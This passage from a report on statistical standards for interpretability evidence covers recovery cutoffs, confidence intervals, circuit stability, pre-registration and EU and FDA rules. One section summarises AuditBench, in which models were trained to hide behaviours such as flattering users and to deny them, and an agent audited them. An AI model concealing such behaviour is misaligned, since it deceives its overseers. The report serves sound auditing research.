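The correlation of −0.78 comes from one model, one set of questions and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues report that it changes sign on other tasks. It is weak evidence that faithful circuits are worse for pruning, but a stronger reason not to assume they are good for it.

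Another job was quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. The circuits determined which components would keep full precision. Across nine ranking methods, the accuracy the model kept was correlated with recovery under zero ablation (0.73) but had no clear relationship with recovery under patching (0.23). Seth and colleagues suggest that the damage from rounding is more like zeroing components than like swapping in values from another prompt. If they are right, researchers should choose a faithfulness test that resembles the intended use before they choose a cutoff.

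The choice between patching and zero ablation can largely determine how many circuits pass. Seth and colleagues also ran one search method on six language models and two tasks, which gave 12 circuits. With a 70% cutoff, all 12 would pass under patching, where the lowest score was 91%, but only seven would pass under zero ablation, where scores ranged from 24% to 100%.

Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task. Fine-tuning only the 30% of components that a circuit ranked highest worked no better than fine-tuning a random 30%. Over 16 comparisons, the average difference in accuracy was −0.1 percentage points.

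Scores for sparse autoencoders predict usefulness only slightly better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared how easily people could interpret an autoencoder's features with how well those features worked for steering (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations). The rank correlation was about 0.30. If there are no ties, this means the more interpretable of two autoencoders would be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship weakened, and sometimes reversed, for autoencoders that use more features at once.

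*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test with planted faults. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It generated a varied set of unfinished texts for the model to continue, and didn't look inside the model.

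Tools that examine or alter a model's activations did less well. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering a model towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced accurate clues when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone but didn't help the agent. The agent used the tools too little, couldn't tell the clues from noise, or failed to turn the clues into a correct guess.

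*AuditBench* shows that a tool's score in isolation can be a poor guide to its value in an investigation. None of these tools was a circuit with a recovery score, so the paper can't show how useful a recovery of 70% is. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their planted behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations. A cutoff that works for one kind of planted fault may therefore fail for other kinds, or for faults that weren't planted.

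Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". On present evidence, a researcher who wants to claim that a circuit with 70% recovery is good enough for a job has to test it on that job.

### Weighing the cost of each mistake

Even a direct test leaves some doubt about whether an explanation is adequate, meaning good enough for its intended use. How much doubt is tolerable depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the explanation is adequate, given all the evidence. Passing it risks a false pass, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false pass). Rejecting it risks a false rejection, with an expected cost of p × C(false rejection). Passing is the cheaper choice when p is above

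p* = C(false pass) / (C(false pass) + C(false rejection))

Suppose a company will stop checking a model's refusals by hand if it accepts the explanation. If it accepts an inadequate explanation, the missed failures will cost $1.9 million. If it rejects an adequate one, it will spend $100,000 on unnecessary checks. The ratio of these costs is 19 to 1, so p* is 19/20, and the company should be at least 95% confident that the explanation is adequate before accepting it. If the two mistakes cost the same, 50% would be enough.

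The 95% is a level of confidence, not a recovery score. A company might be 95% confident in an explanation with 75% recovery if similar explanations had nearly always worked for the same job. It might have little confidence in one with 98% recovery if wrong explanations often scored that high.

The costs can still help to set the recovery cutoff, because they limit how many wrong explanations the company can afford to let through. Let π be the share of candidate explanations that are adequate and h the chance that an adequate one passes. If the company knows only whether an explanation passed, the share of inadequate ones that also pass can be at most

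π × h / (1 − π) × C(false rejection) / C(false pass)

In the earlier example, a fifth of the candidate circuits were right and 90% of the right ones passed. With a loss ratio of 19 to 1, the share of wrong explanations that pass can be at most 0.225 / 19, or about 1.2%. A cutoff that lets 5% of them pass would be too low for this company, but it might suit a researcher who only wants to choose a circuit for further study.

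The losses assigned to each kind of error are often guesses, especially for harms that have never happened, but writing them down lets other people dispute them. It also shows when a cutoff can't serve its intended purpose. If a false pass would do 999 times as much harm as a false rejection, the cutoff could let through only about 0.02% of wrong explanations. A researcher would have to test more than 10,000 wrong explanations to confirm a rate that low.

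## Testing a score against the cutoff

A researcher who has justified a cutoff still has to show that the circuit meets it. The lower end of the score's confidence interval has to reach the cutoff, as in a drug trial, because a circuit whose true recovery is 65% will sometimes score 70% by luck.

### How many prompts a test needs

The simplest interval comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If every prompt gets a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher draws n prompts at random, the true average has at least a 1 − δ chance of lying within

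√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one. For a 95% interval, δ is 0.05. The table applies this to a circuit with a measured recovery of 74% and a cutoff of 70%.

| Prompts | Half-width of the interval | Lower limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 points | 64.4% | Fails |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 71.0% | Passes |

The failure doesn't show that the true recovery is below 70%, only that 200 prompts can't rule it out.

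To get a half-width of ε, the researcher needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

A half-width of 5 points takes 738 prompts. Clearing a 70% cutoff takes 1,153 prompts if the measured score is 74%, and 18,445 if it is 71%. Planning for more is sensible, since the measured score may come out below the true one.

Hoeffding's formula gives a much larger sample size than necessary when each prompt is scored as a success or a failure. Suppose a circuit must favour refusing on at least 99.9% of dangerous requests. The formula requires about 1.8 million prompts to show this, even if the circuit never fails. A circuit with a true success rate of 99.9% passes n prompts in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 2.5% at n = 3,688, so 3,688 prompts without a failure are enough.

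### Scores outside the range

Recovery on a single prompt can be negative or far above 100%, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it directly. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) solves this by clipping the scores, so that negative scores count as 0% and scores above 100% count as 100%. Asiaee argues that extreme values often come from unnatural activations and have little meaning. But clipping changes what the researcher is measuring. If a circuit scores −100% on half the prompts and 100% on the other half, clipping raises its average from 0% to 50%.

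Clipping also doesn't help if recovery is the average restored effect divided by the average gap, because that calculation produces no per-prompt scores to clip. Statisticians use the same ratio in drug trials with a placebo group. *Conducting the non-inferiority test for the means with unknown coefficient of variation* describes several ways to test it. One is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original data, with replacement, and recalculates the ratio for each.

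Another way avoids the division. If the clean score is higher than the corrupted one on average, recovery exceeds 70% exactly when the average of

patched − 0.7 × clean − 0.3 × corrupted

is above zero. The researcher calculates this for each prompt and checks that the lower confidence limit of the average is positive. In the original worked example it comes to 2.5 − 2.8 + 0.3 = 0, exactly on the cutoff. Prompts with hardly any gap then can't produce enormous percentages.

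### Checking the score while the test runs

These intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. In practice, people check the results as they come in and stop when they like what they see. With an ordinary 95% interval and one check, a circuit whose true recovery is exactly 70% has a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing. If the researcher makes ten evenly spaced checks and stops at the first pass, the chance is nearly 10%.

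Asiaee proposes replacing the single interval with a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every prompt. There is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's formula but divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points. After n prompts, it replaces δ with

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

and these add up to δ over all n. Permission to look is expensive. At 2,000 prompts the half-width grows from 3.0 points to 7.0, so the circuit that scored 74% now has a lower limit of 67% and fails. It would need about 6,800 prompts to pass.

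A second version needs far fewer prompts when scores vary little. In it, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, prompt by prompt, that the true average isn't 70%. If the average is 70%, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching $20 is good evidence against 70%. The confidence sequence runs this game for every possible average and keeps those against which the gambler hasn't yet reached $20.

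Asiaee tried both versions on circuits for Wang and colleagues' task in GPT-2 small, with a limit of 2,000 prompts:

| Heads in the circuit | Measured recovery | Prompts to confirm 90% (Hoeffding) | Prompts to confirm 90% (betting) | Prompts to confirm 95% (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 97.0% | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
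| 13 | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The Hoeffding version couldn't confirm 95% for any of them. The betting version needs fewer tests and doesn't seem to be less accurate. In 500 runs on another network, Asiaee checked the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting sequence contained the true value in 96.6% of the runs.

Three heads were enough to confirm 95% recovery, although Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 heads. Patching is a lenient test because heads outside the circuit can contribute to the score, and a narrow interval doesn't make it stricter. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a score reliably but can't show that the score captures the real mechanism. *Position* (2026) audited 30 interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to identify a mechanism from the paper's measurements.

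### Declaring what the average covers

Asiaee's method also requires researchers to state which prompts and interventions the score averages over. Experiments on a network that reads handwritten digits show why. Asiaee made simplified versions of the network that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some internal values between two images, in both the original and a simplified network, and recorded whether the two networks still gave the same answer.

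One simplified version with 256 units agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each test swapped about a tenth of its units. The betting sequence confirmed agreement of at least 90% after 64 tests, compared with 1,141 for Hoeffding. When each test swapped about half the units, agreement fell to 68.9%, and none of the 12 simplified networks reached 90%. Because the result depended on the swap rate, a report of confirmed 90% fidelity is incomplete without it.

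Researchers may want to concentrate on cases where a circuit seems likely to fail. Suppose 1% of requests are disguised, and a circuit recovers 90% on plain requests but nothing on disguised ones. Its true average is 89.1%. If disguised requests make up half of the test, the raw average drops to 45%. The researcher can correct this by weighting each score by how common that kind of request is in the target population, relative to the test:

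0.5 × (0.99 / 0.5) × 90% + 0.5 × (0.01 / 0.5) × 0% = 89.1%

Asiaee applies such weights to interventions, and always draws some tests from the target population so that no weight becomes too large. Targeted sampling didn't reach a verdict in fewer tests than random sampling. To confirm 90% agreement for a borderline network, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests, and two targeted schemes took 1,708 and 3,800. To show that a poor network was below 70%, random sampling took a median of 88 tests, and the targeted schemes took 201 and 118. Each method was run only five times, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Targeted sampling may still find more failures to study.

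Testing many circuits and reporting the best is another way to pass by luck. If 20 circuits each have an independent 2.5% chance of wrongly passing, at least one will pass 40% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. If the circuit that scored 74% on 2,000 prompts was the best of 20, its lower limit falls from 71.0% to 69.9%, and it narrowly fails. The researcher can instead choose the best circuit on one set of prompts and test only that circuit on a new set, which needs no correction.

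### Searching again with different prompts

All of this applies to a circuit the researcher has already chosen, but a new search might find a different one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) bootstrapped the search prompts 100 times and repeated the whole search each time, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, and it averaged 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

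One cause is that an edge matters more on some prompts than on others. In GPT-2 small, on Wang and colleagues' task, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often close to half its average. With a fast approximation that many searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the average, using 100 prompts gives a standard error of one tenth of the average. But the search then keeps only some edges, so a small error can change whether a borderline edge is in the circuit.

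The bootstrap may exaggerate the instability, because each resampled set contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some several times. When Méloux and colleagues generated new sets of prompts instead, the index rose to 0.79. The bootstrapped circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on an average of 44% of prompts. Many of these circuits would fail a demanding recovery test, and those that passed might resemble each other more.

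If another search finds a different circuit that also recovers at least 70%, the first circuit still meets that threshold, but the claim that it is the circuit the model uses becomes much harder to defend. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a stable core in its word-copying circuits. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by circuits for most kinds of words were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

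Nikankin and colleagues use the bootstrap within a single search to keep only edges whose effect has a consistent sign. Their interval is flawed because they divide the standard deviation of an edge's score across resamples by the square root of the number of resamples. Researchers could therefore make the interval as narrow as they like by resampling more often, without testing any new prompts.

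Méloux and colleagues recommend that every circuit paper report the average Jaccard index and the variation in the circuit's error under resampling. Readers could then tell whether the published list of edges is one of many possible lists.

### What a pass covers

A narrow interval applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. Relying on the score for other kinds of prompts requires something like the constancy assumption in drug trials, but interpretability researchers can check it by running the circuit on those prompts.

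In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuits for four tasks on three models. They wrote 32 variants of the tasks, changing one thing at a time. In the sentences about Mary and John, for example, they added a third person, switched to the passive, or replaced the names with letters. For each variant, they found a circuit using 5% of the model's edges and tested it on 200 prompts from a related variant. They scored each circuit by recovery, with the fully ablated model as the baseline.

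Some drop in the score could be due to chance, so Rai and colleagues estimated a noise floor for each variant. They bootstrapped the variant's test prompts twice, recorded the difference between the circuit's two scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the difference that only 5% of repeats exceeded. The floors had a median of 5.6 points and ranged from 1.3 to 21.9. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' floors.

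| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. In one box task, the prompt lists eight objects and their boxes, then names one box, and the model must supply its object. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using questions about the first box recovered 93% on those questions and 27% on questions about the eighth, so it would pass a 70% cutoff if tested only on the prompts used to find it.

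The noise floors also show how Hoeffding's formula compares with real data. A floor measures the difference between two noisy scores, so dividing it by √2 gives the approximate half-width of one score's interval. The median half-width is 4.0 points for 200 prompts, less than half of Hoeffding's 9.6. The noisiest variant's is 15.5, which can exceed Hoeffding's figure because these scores weren't clipped. Rai and colleagues dropped another variant, with a floor of about 122 points, because the full model and the baseline scored almost the same on it.

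The 43 pairs that transferred both ways may include circuits that are worse on one variant than on the other. With a noise floor of 20 points, a circuit could lose 19 and still count as transferring, so a noisier test would produce more transfers. A stricter rule would treat each comparison as a non-inferiority test, with a margin set in advance.

Mixing different prompts into one test doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mixture of addition and box questions. The circuit they found scored 92% on addition and 70% on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −17% on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 12% on addition. Only 2% of the mixed circuit's edges were in neither of the separate circuits, so it looks like two mechanisms joined together, which its score would not reveal. Most of their other mixtures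 gave the same result.

A circuit can also transfer too well. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits made of attention heads and other large components, across six tasks and five models. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Such a circuit may contain parts that the model needs for almost everything, and those parts would explain little about any one task.

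A claim about all eight boxes should therefore require each box's lower limit to reach the cutoff. Hoeffding's formula gives 738 prompts per box for a half-width of 5 points. This needs no Bonferroni correction because the claim fails if any box fails, so testing more boxes doesn't make the claim more likely to pass.

### Fixing the test in advance

A researcher who sees a lower limit of 68% may be tempted to justify a 65% cutoff. Pre-specification prevents this only if it covers the whole calculation.

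McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four pass marks, or bars, before analysing a tiny network trained to keep track of nested brackets:

| What the test compares | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answers of the proposed algorithm and the model (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| The weights of the explanation and the model (squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
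| Predicted and measured effects of ablation (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

McCann reported the first result as a near miss, at 1.74 times the limit, and traced most of it to the model's uncertainty about how deeply the brackets were nested. The other three results were passes, but they mean nothing, as McCann openly explains. The explanation being tested was the trained network itself with its parts labeled, so the weights couldn't differ. For the correlations, the original plan specified a fast approximation of each component's effect, which gave values between −0.63 and 0.59 on five versions of the network. McCann kept the 0.99 threshold but replaced the approximation with a method whose predictions must mathematically equal the measured effects, apart from rounding, so a clear failure became an automatic pass.

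McCann calls a change to the training method the one deviation from the plan, but the paper also describes three other changes. It used the new prediction method, a different kind of explanation and a tenth of the planned test samples. Readers can judge these changes only because McCann disclosed them.

McCann first put the bars to a real test by using the explanation of one network to predict the behaviour of four others trained from different starting points. Three of the four met the bar for answers, but all four missed the other bars by a wide margin, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. McCann kept the bars unchanged and proposed that the misses occurred because the networks do the same computation with their internal coordinates rotated. Results from nine separately trained copies of a larger model, Pythia-70m, supported this. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy mostly failed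 on the others, but after a rotation it reconstructed 85% to 99% of the variation in their activations. In the small networks, however, better alignment of the weights still left a difference 280 times the bar.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a routine called Predict–Intervene–Validate. The researcher registers a prediction and its pass mark before generating the test data, then checks the prediction on new models. Next, the researcher intervenes directly on the proposed mechanism, with controls. Finally, the researcher tests whether the claim holds under new conditions, without adjusting any settings. Bugaud also calculates how large a sample each stage needs.

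In a trial of the routine on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 hypotheses missed their pass marks. For the mechanism Bugaud later studied, predictions about 300 new models had a precision of 97.8%, meaning that nearly all the models picked out were correct picks. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale, which puts the lower 95% confidence limit on the success rate at about 97.7% if the tests were independent. Bugaud reports the 13 failures, so readers can see how many attempts lay behind the successes.

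Two other papers show how to handle a score that misses the cutoff. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) set a cutoff in advance of 8.25 percentage points for an improvement in accuracy. The improvement was 6.4 points, and the paper labels the result "UNCLEAR". It also marks which of its analyses had rules fixed in advance and which were exploratory. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) sets the wording of the claim for each possible outcome before collecting any data. All three tests in its first stage failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. The paper stores a digital fingerprint of the criteria so that later edits can be detected. A fingerprint is more convincing if someone outside the project holds a dated copy.

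None of this shows that a cutoff is right. McCann chose 0.0001 by judging when further testing would stop revealing new disagreements, not by looking at the scores of wrong explanations. McCann did test one wrong model, which confused neighbouring nesting depths. It scored 0.226, while the real model scored 0.00023 on the same test. Any cutoff between those two numbers would have passed the real model and rejected the wrong one, so the real model's near miss is weak evidence against the explanation. Moving the cutoff after seeing the score would still be a mistake, because a subtler error might score much closer to the real model. A researcher could measure such errors first and then set a better cutoff for the next network.

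## What a standard for safety-relevant claims should require

A claim about a model is safety-relevant if people could be harmed by relying on it when it is wrong. The developer who makes the claim usually wants it to pass, which is a good reason for someone else to help set the standard. European law already requires explanations of some AI systems, but the provisions closest to interpretability set no pass threshold.

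### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, has special rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must write technical documents showing that these systems comply. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documents must contain, including:

- "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", with the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them (point 2(b))
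- an assessment of the technical measures that help the system's users interpret its outputs (point 2(e))
- the metrics and the test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign (point 2(g))
- a description of why the performance metrics suit the system (point 4)

None of these points sets a minimum score for an explanation. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the wording of points 2(b) and 2(e) is unchanged in the amended text Mahale quotes. Point 4 requires developers to justify their metrics but not their cutoffs, so a developer could explain why accuracy is the right metric without saying why 90% is enough.

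Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence for these documents, but the Act doesn't clearly require it. It lists "general logic" among the design specifications, alongside what the system is meant to optimise, so a developer could plausibly satisfy the requirement without identifying any circuits.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people have a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, a European consumer group, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must be able to use the explanation to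 challenge the decision. A circuit with a high recovery score could easily fail that test, because a list of attention heads wouldn't tell someone who was refused a loan which debts or payments counted against them.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar approach in 2023. It rejected generic reasons for refusing credit. If a lender based a refusal on spending data, the lender had to name the behaviour that led to it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes such rules as requiring an outcome while leaving the method open.

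Technical standards could supply more detail, but Europe's are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites the delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the uses listed in the Act and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The amendment also requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", so there is still time to decide how such standards should treat interpretability scores.

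### Whether the standard needs a number

The simplest standard would require the same recovery, perhaps 70%, for every safety-relevant claim. Developers would know the target before they started, and an assessor could check whether a claim met it without understanding the model. No company could argue for a lower threshold in its own case. The 80–125% range for generic drugs shows that a uniform standard can work.

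That range works because companies all measure the amount of drug in the blood, and in much the same way. Even so, regulators narrow it for drugs like warfarin. Circuits have no equivalent measurement. Two companies could both report 70% using different ablations and scales, and a loss of 30% can leave one model refusing a dangerous request and another complying.

A cutoff chosen for each claim can take these differences into account, but the company hoping to pass also writes the argument for the cutoff. About half of published non-inferiority trials gave no reason for their margin. Claim-specific cutoffs therefore need an outside reviewer who can reject a bad reason, as the EMA does when it advises companies on their trials.

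Mechanistic Validity, the framework that contains the 70% cutoff, also offers an alternative to scores. *Verdicts* sorts claims into five tiers, each of which adds to the requirements of the one below:

| Tier | Main evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim that could turn out false, and at least one measurement | An autoencoder feature that responds mostly to nouns |
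| Causally suggestive | Ablating the components does more damage than ablating the same number at random | Wang and colleagues' names |
| Mechanistically supported | The components are sufficient, and ablating them affects this behaviour much more than others | Hanna and colleagues' years |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions identify the same mechanism | Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence |
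| Validated (within scope) | Every component's function is known, and a new numerical prediction has proved correct | A one-layer model that does modular addition |

The argument for tiers over numerical scores is that a score such as 0.73 suggests more precision than the evidence supports. Scores would also hide the difference in kind between a claim that rests on one experiment and one that five independent methods support. The weakest type of evidence determines the tier, so if the measurement is unreliable, the claim stays at "Proposed" however strong the other evidence looks.

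*Verdicts* also labels evidence "Underdetermined" when it fits several explanations equally well. Its example is the docstring circuit, which may track which variable belongs to which argument or may copy from a fixed position. The published patching results fit both accounts. Testing prompts on which the two accounts predict different outputs would help to choose between them, but raising the recovery cutoff wouldn't.

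However, tiers still require a cutoff. To reach the third tier, a circuit must reproduce the behaviour "to within a stated tolerance", and the researcher has to choose that tolerance. The tiers also don't account for what could go wrong. Several methods might agree on a circuit for refusing plainly worded requests but all miss the mechanism for refusing disguised ones. The placement of the examples is also debatable. Hanna and colleagues' circuit is in the third tier, yet it failed all three stricter tests that Shi and colleagues applied.

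Requiring the top tier for safety-relevant claims would rule out almost all of them. *Verdict Tier 5* requires a table of what every component does, a complete account of how information flows between them, and examples just outside the claim's scope on which the mechanism fails. Both of its examples of validated claims are about toy models.

Lan and colleagues would start with shared practices and avoid exact thresholds that nobody has justified. They begin with a dispute that no threshold could have settled, in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want a public platform for replications, failed experiments and criticism, which researchers would use to develop a minimal set of guidelines. Claims that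 didn't follow the guidelines would carry a warning that they were uncertain.

They illustrate this with an imaginary audit of a model that reads descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. A study has used activation patching to identify the components responsible. The auditors check assay sensitivity by confirming that the corrupted descriptions make the model worse, and they reproduce the main results. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the logits of "urgent" and "non urgent", several of the supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one. They reject the claim and ask for a new study with the metrics fixed in advance.

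Finding that mistake did not require a pass threshold. But even a study with good methods would leave open how much a circuit can miss, and Lan and colleagues allow for numbers there. Their sample criteria for circuits require the model's behaviour to survive "within a small, predefined tolerance". Their objection to arbitrary thresholds is compatible with a cutoff justified for a particular claim.

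A workable standard could therefore combine several of these ideas, using common measurement practices and a cutoff that depends on the claim. A tier could describe the kind of evidence behind the claim, and Mahale's filability rule could show whether other defensible analyses agree, but neither would determine how much loss is acceptable.

### What a causal claim assumes

A recovery score measures what changed when a researcher intervened on a model. It supports a claim about the cause only if certain assumptions hold. In *Position*, Lin and Liu argue that papers should state them. For the circuit of Wang and colleagues, they list three assumptions:

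- The circuit includes every pathway that contributes to the behaviour.
- Patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
- The logit difference captures the behaviour the researchers want to explain.

Patching a direction in a model's activations can change its behaviour as expected without showing which direction the model really uses. In a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues, patching what looked like the right direction had the expected effect, but so did activating a different direction nearby.

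Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in the abstract whether their paper makes a causal claim and, if so, on what basis. In the main text, researchers would number their assumptions and give the evidence for each. They would also test each important assumption, or at least name a finding that would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption were false. Lin and Liu take the idea from econometrics, where researchers still argue about causes but readers know which assumptions to challenge.

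Their evidence that papers don't already do this comes from two audits. In the smaller one, a single coder examined ten papers chosen to represent different methods. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions it needed, and three did so in part. The other two kept the score separate from the causal claim, and both were about how interpretability methods fail.

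The larger audit covered 30 papers and again found no such sections, but this is limited evidence because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and would probably have missed a section in the body of a paper. They also disagreed often. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it used a score in their place. Depending on how the disagreements are settled, 19 or 26 papers made that substitution.

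Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. They accept that the audits can't show how common the problem is across the field, and their argument doesn't depend on it. If patching has activated a dormant pathway, a 95% recovery may be no better evidence for the proposed mechanism than a 40% recovery.

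A disclosure rule could produce standard paragraphs that authors paste into every paper, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. Some trial reports in medical journals similarly justify a margin only by saying that researchers "deemed" it appropriate. Empty wording is easier to spot when authors must name a result that would disprove each assumption.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

How much evidence a claim needs should also depend on how people will use the claim. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the FDA, applies this principle to AI models that help show whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. It addresses whether a model's outputs are trustworthy for a particular purpose, and its method of rating risk would also suit interpretability claims.

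A company first states the question it wants to answer and the exact role the model will play. It then rates the model's influence, meaning how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Separately, it rates the consequence of a wrong decision, taking into account how severe the harm would be and how likely. FDA gives two hypothetical examples:

| | Monitoring trial participants | Filling vials |
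|---|---|---|
| What the AI model does | Predicts who is at low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after a dose | Checks images of every vial for the wrong volume |
| Other evidence | None | The manufacturer measures a sample from each batch |
| Influence | High | Low |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Overall risk | High | Medium |

A high-risk model has to meet stricter performance criteria, and the company must describe those criteria in more detail. The ratings rely on judgment, so FDA encourages companies to discuss them with the agency early.

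Suppose a company has a circuit that seems to explain why its model refuses dangerous requests. If staff plan to stop testing refusals because of it, the circuit's influence is high. If they will only use it to decide which requests to test first, its influence is low, because the tests can still catch a failure. A missed failure would be equally harmful in both cases. If an explanation isn't good enough for one use, the company can therefore choose a use where it has less influence, without changing the cutoff. This is consistent with the cost-based approach to cutoffs, since other tests reduce the expected cost of wrongly passing an explanation.

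Companies could misuse the system by calling an explanation "supporting evidence" when they depend on it. A reviewer can check for this by asking what the company would have done without the explanation. If the company would have kept testing refusals by hand, the explanation's influence isn't low.

The FDA's framework isn't settled policy. In January 2026, the agency and the EMA published ten joint principles for using AI in drug development, which also take a risk-based approach, according to *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026). But in June, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still listed the January 2025 version of the guidance. The agency has also lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer, and it is uncertain how quickly its AI plans will proceed, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*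 (Bilodeau, 2026). Even a final version of the guidance would normally be a nonbinding recommendation.

### Requirements from drug regulation

The history of non-inferiority margins suggests some rules that a standard for interpretability could adopt now, without choosing a common number.

Every cutoff should have a written reason, specific enough for another researcher to work out the same number. "Most circuits score above 70%" wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't account for wrong explanations or the intended use. Writing the reason takes little time. The experiments behind it take more work, but they use computing time and don't put patients at risk. The amended AI Act already lets smaller companies supply the information in Annex IV on a simplified form, which assessors must accept. A one-page record of the cutoff would fit that approach.

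A standard that only requires researchers to give a reason for their threshold can't lock in a bad number, and each new claim gives them a chance to improve on the last one. Some researchers will still think it too early for any standard. Lan and colleagues reply that early drafts expose disagreements, and that general methods such as activation patching will probably outlast particular techniques. The objection is stronger against a fixed number, which can stay in use long after people forget the reason for it. The FDA's 50% rule, for example, has lasted three decades.

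A standard needs separate thresholds for "better than nothing" and "good enough for this use", which correspond to M1 and M2 in a drug trial. Controls with wrong explanations determine the lower threshold, and the harm from relying on an incomplete explanation determines the higher one. A researcher who claims only that some components contribute to refusal would have to meet just the lower threshold, so exploratory work would still require little effort.

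Once a company needs a good enough score to release a product or drop a safety check, its engineers have an incentive to search for circuits that score well. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that sufficiency scores can rise without any change in the model's predictions or in the explanations. Keeping the final test prompts secret helps, but engineers can exploit a flawed metric on new prompts too. The wrong explanations should therefore go through the same search as the real one. The limit for the intended use also helps if it applies to performance on the job itself, such as predicting refusals, because a circuit can't meet it just by scoring well on recovery.

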